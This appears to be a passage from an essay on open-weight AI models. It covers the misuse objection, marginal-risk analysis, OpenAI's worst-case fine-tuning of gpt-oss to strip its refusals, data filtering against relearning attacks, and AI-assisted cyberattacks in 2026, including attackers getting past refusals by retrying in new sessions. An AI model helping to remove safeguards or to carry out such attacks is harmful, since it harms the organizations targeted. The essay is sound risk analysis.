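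Those companies don't necessarily share the aims of the people who like their models. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said in November that the company had published DeepInfer to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. "When AGI arrives, you won't care which firm develops it," he added, according to Yicai Global. Howard argues that people should care a great deal which firm develops it. DeepSeek may be spreading power as a side effect of trying to go faster, and it could stop publishing if doing so no longer helped. The October remark crediting DeepSeek with speeding up technology, if it is kache's, is closer to Gao's reasoning than to Howard's.

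The US government treats the models mainly as a matter of national rivalry. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that within days of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, the Senate's Democratic leader was repeating talk of a "Sputnik moment". They complain that people are too preoccupied with who is winning to ask basic questions. The power argument concerns one of those questions, because a country can win the race and still leave its citizens dependent on two or three companies.

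On 19 October 2026, the US government banned federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's tools, though private companies may still use them, Wright reports. In late November, Reuters reported on US limits on Chinese developers' use of computing power overseas. How much such limits hurt these developers will depend on how well Chinese chips can make up for the lost computing power. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) explain in *deepseekv4 16t day 0 to day 43 performance* that DeepSeek designed V4 partly to run on Huawei's Ascend chips.

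If the limits work, they will slow the next Chinese models, including the ones Americans were hoping to download, but they can't affect the copies of V4 already on American laptops.

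## The misuse objection to releasing weights

Supporters of open release like the fact that nobody can take back a downloaded model. People who worry about misuse don't, because some of the people holding copies will be criminals. Their case goes roughly as follows:

1. Some people would use a capable model to do serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a biological weapon.
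2. A developer that keeps its weights can watch how people use the model, train it to refuse dangerous requests and ban customers who abuse it.
3. A developer that releases the weights gives up these controls for good.
4. Releasing a capable model therefore leads to serious harm that would not otherwise have happened.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version of the misuse objection, covering disinformation, phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure.

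Few people dispute that a release is permanent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes that year's International AI Safety Report, which found "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Ordinary software has the same problem. In November 2026 the company ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool for testing a network's defences, because attackers were using it. Other programmers had already made their own versions, which anyone can still get, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

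The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that companies hosting a model could still cooperate with its developer to catch abuse, and that the largest models need more hardware than most criminals own. But nobody can monitor a model running on someone's own machine, so if a scammer rehearsed a phone call with kache's *talk*, the rehearsal would be as private as any other conversation.

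Finally, whoever holds the weights can remove the model's safety training.

Most of the disagreement is about how much extra harm follows from all this.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk an open model adds to what society already faces from closed models and older technology such as web search. They examined seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six left out information needed to judge the marginal risk. They propose a six-step analysis for assessing it.

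In phishing, a scammer sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money. The first step in the analysis is to define the threat precisely, which here is a scammer with little skill who uses an open model to write a personal email to each target. The next step is to consider the existing risk and defences. Scammers managed without language models for decades, and spam filters can catch their messages whoever or whatever wrote them.

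The fourth step is to estimate what the open model adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scammer can write 1,000 emails a month by hand, 15,000 with a closed model that sometimes refuses, and 20,000 with an open model that never does. If filters stop 98% of them, 20 of the handwritten emails get through, compared with 300 from the closed model and 400 from the open one. The open model therefore gets 380 more emails through than writing by hand, but only 100 more than the closed model. If the closed model's developer bans him on the first day, the open model again adds close to 380.

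The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders can adapt. A filter that stopped 99% of emails would halve all these figures. The last step is to state the assumptions. This example assumes that filters catch a model's emails as often as a person's, and that the scammer was limited by the work of writing emails, though the limit may have been collecting the money.

Hazell's phishing study, which Kapoor and colleagues examined, identified the threat clearly but had no evidence on whether open models help scammers get past existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the study can't establish how large the danger is, but they don't conclude that it is imaginary.

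The marginal risk varies across other kinds of misuse. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models, which people were already using to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The models ran on ordinary laptops and even phones, and the harm to victims was well documented. The researchers judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, and at the time they knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model successfully.

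Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits. Even if two people agreed on the size of a marginal risk, one who fears concentrated power could accept it while the other found it intolerable.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing its open-weights model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about an altered copy. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an expert attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They took on that role themselves and produced a version that almost never refused and was still about as capable as the original.

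They also trained the model further on biology problems, which it worked on with a web browser, and on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with three open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

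| Area | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | one point better on one test, worse on three | generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, four outside tests by SecureBio | about the same on average | about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking puzzles, professional level | worse | no comparison |
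| Simulated networks | both scored zero without hints | no comparison |

The hacking practice made almost no difference. Wallace and colleagues blamed most of the failures on general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which a few hundred puzzles couldn't fix.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, which contributed to its decision to publish the model. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But it gave the extra training only to its own model, so the other open models' scores understate what an attacker could get out of them. If anything, this overstates how much risk gpt-oss added.

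The hacking results are less reassuring. OpenAI used simple tools and concedes in the paper that more elaborate software around the model could have raised its scores. It also estimates that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional ones, and suggests that so many attempts would deter an attacker who wanted to stay hidden. Attackers in late 2026 have more elaborate software, and many don't seem to mind being noticed.

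The comparison is also out of date. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag imply that the best open models had passed it on general tests by October 2025, and that in cybersecurity they can now do roughly what closed models could in the spring of 2026. A score of zero on OpenAI's simulated networks in 2025 is very weak evidence of what the best open models can do now.

Marginal risk can also stay small at every release while the total keeps growing. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5% more effective than the last one did, each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but attackers end up 63% more effective. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. They thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

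*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive testing and an outside audit for any open model that surpasses the best closed ones. It also says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. Its rule would usually spare open developers the heaviest scrutiny, since their models trail the best closed ones by several months. But closed models come with monitoring and bans, so an open model of the same ability is more useful to a criminal.

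### Filtering the training data

If attackers can undo safety training, a developer could try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For others, the team removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version of the filter used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage of training, and running it took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

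Filtering left the models with little knowledge of the biology used as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models held up well when the team then tried to teach them the missing material, through as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

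This is the most encouraging technical result for anyone who wants models to be both open and safe, but it still leaves attackers plenty of room. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of what each model read in training, so a determined attacker could continue training for much longer. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences the team tried survived an attack that combined supplied documents with further training. The models were also weak, because the team trained them only until they could answer half the questions on a four-option biology test, where guessing would get a quarter right.

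OpenAI had less success. It roughly halved some of the biology in gpt-oss's training data, but the model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Halving is probably too weak, because a fact that would have appeared in a thousand documents still appears in five hundred.

Filtering is also better suited to biology than to hacking. Most people would never notice that their model knew little about dangerous viruses. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or to exploit it, and a model without that skill would be a poor programmer.

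### Attacks with open models in 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Attackers were combining "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" with software that security testers had written to let a model carry out an attack step by step, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The resellers sell unauthorized access to models that run on a company's servers. Some victims had outages, and others had their systems broken into.

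Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that month that his company was tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and asked the agent to find a way in, giving it very little guidance. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a common type of website flaw. Loui also said that attackers got good enough results from older models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards were easy to get around. If a model refused, they could start a new session and try again.

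Safety advocates can fairly say that the 2024 judgment of Kapoor and colleagues is now out of date. Criminals now use open models to find and exploit flaws, partly because the models are cheap.

Supporters of open release can point to the rest of the NCSC's account. The agency found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the tools used by the agents "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". The attacks are also easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future software may be stealthier. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that a week later the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Switzerland, Italy and Germany also described familiar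 attacks that move faster and reach further.

That defence is incomplete because an old trick does a lot of new damage when it is used against ten times as many hospitals, just as the scammer in the phishing example did more harm by sending more of the same emails. Good practice would have stopped most of the attacks, but many organizations don't follow it, and attackers can now find them with little effort.

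Nobody can yet tell how much of the rise is due to open models. The NCSC mentions open models and resold access together and gives no share for either. Without open models, some attackers would turn to the resellers. Loui's account also suggests that these attacks didn't require removing safety training, since people could get past the refusals without changing the weights.

Closed models are misused too. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted, including a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools for exploiting software flaws. Anthropic could interrupt these people and report on them, though the resellers show that a ban doesn't always last. A developer can't do either when a model runs on a criminal's own computer,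 so public reports probably undercount the misuse of open models.

### Defenders and outside researchers

A common reply to the objection is that defenders use the same models. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Linux developers had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

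But Dave Chismon, one of the three officials who wrote the NCSC's November post, had argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports his view that attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, but a hospital that lets an agent act freely on its own network could shut itself down. Even ordinary patching can go wrong, and Johnson mentions recent US outages that seem to result partly from a rush to patch flaws found by AI.

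Most defenders could also use a closed model, so their needs don't automatically justify a release. The reply is strongest for defenders who can't, such as a company that isn't allowed to send its code to anyone else, or a researcher who asks Claude to decompile a suspicious program and is refused.

The lag between closed and open models may help defenders more. If a closed model can find a flaw six months before any open one can, defenders have six months to fix it. But the November attacks show that many would not fix it in that time, since the attackers used weaknesses that their victims could already have fixed.

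Outsiders can also study an open model in ways that closed developers rarely allow. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could test them. Kapoor and colleagues list 11 studies that relied on open weights, including one in which researchers developed attacks on open models that also worked on closed ones. That study showed closed developers a weakness they had to fix, but it also showed the weakness to anyone who wanted to exploit it. Much of this research doesn't require the strongest models, so it supports releasing some models more than releasing all of them.

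### kache on safety and misuse

kache has no known dated reply to the misuse objection. The closest thing is a joke from October 2026 about "aligning the model into being more capable". Safety researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the joke treats it as one more way to improve the product. It suggests a certain impatience with talk about safety. It doesn't show that he thinks misuse is rare or harmless.

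The joke is close to a serious idea, since a model that reliably does what its user wants is more useful and, in one sense, better aligned. But the misuse objection is about who the user is, and a model that writes exactly the emails a phisher asks for is perfectly aligned with him in that sense.

His TBPN remark about YouTube Shorts doesn't answer the objection either, since it isn't about criminals who download a model. By publishing *talk* in 2023, he showed that he was comfortable helping strangers run a model that nobody could monitor, but models were so much weaker then that this reveals little about his view of Kimi K3. Someone who shares his enthusiasm could argue that open models add little to what criminals can already do, but he doesn't make that argument in any known post.
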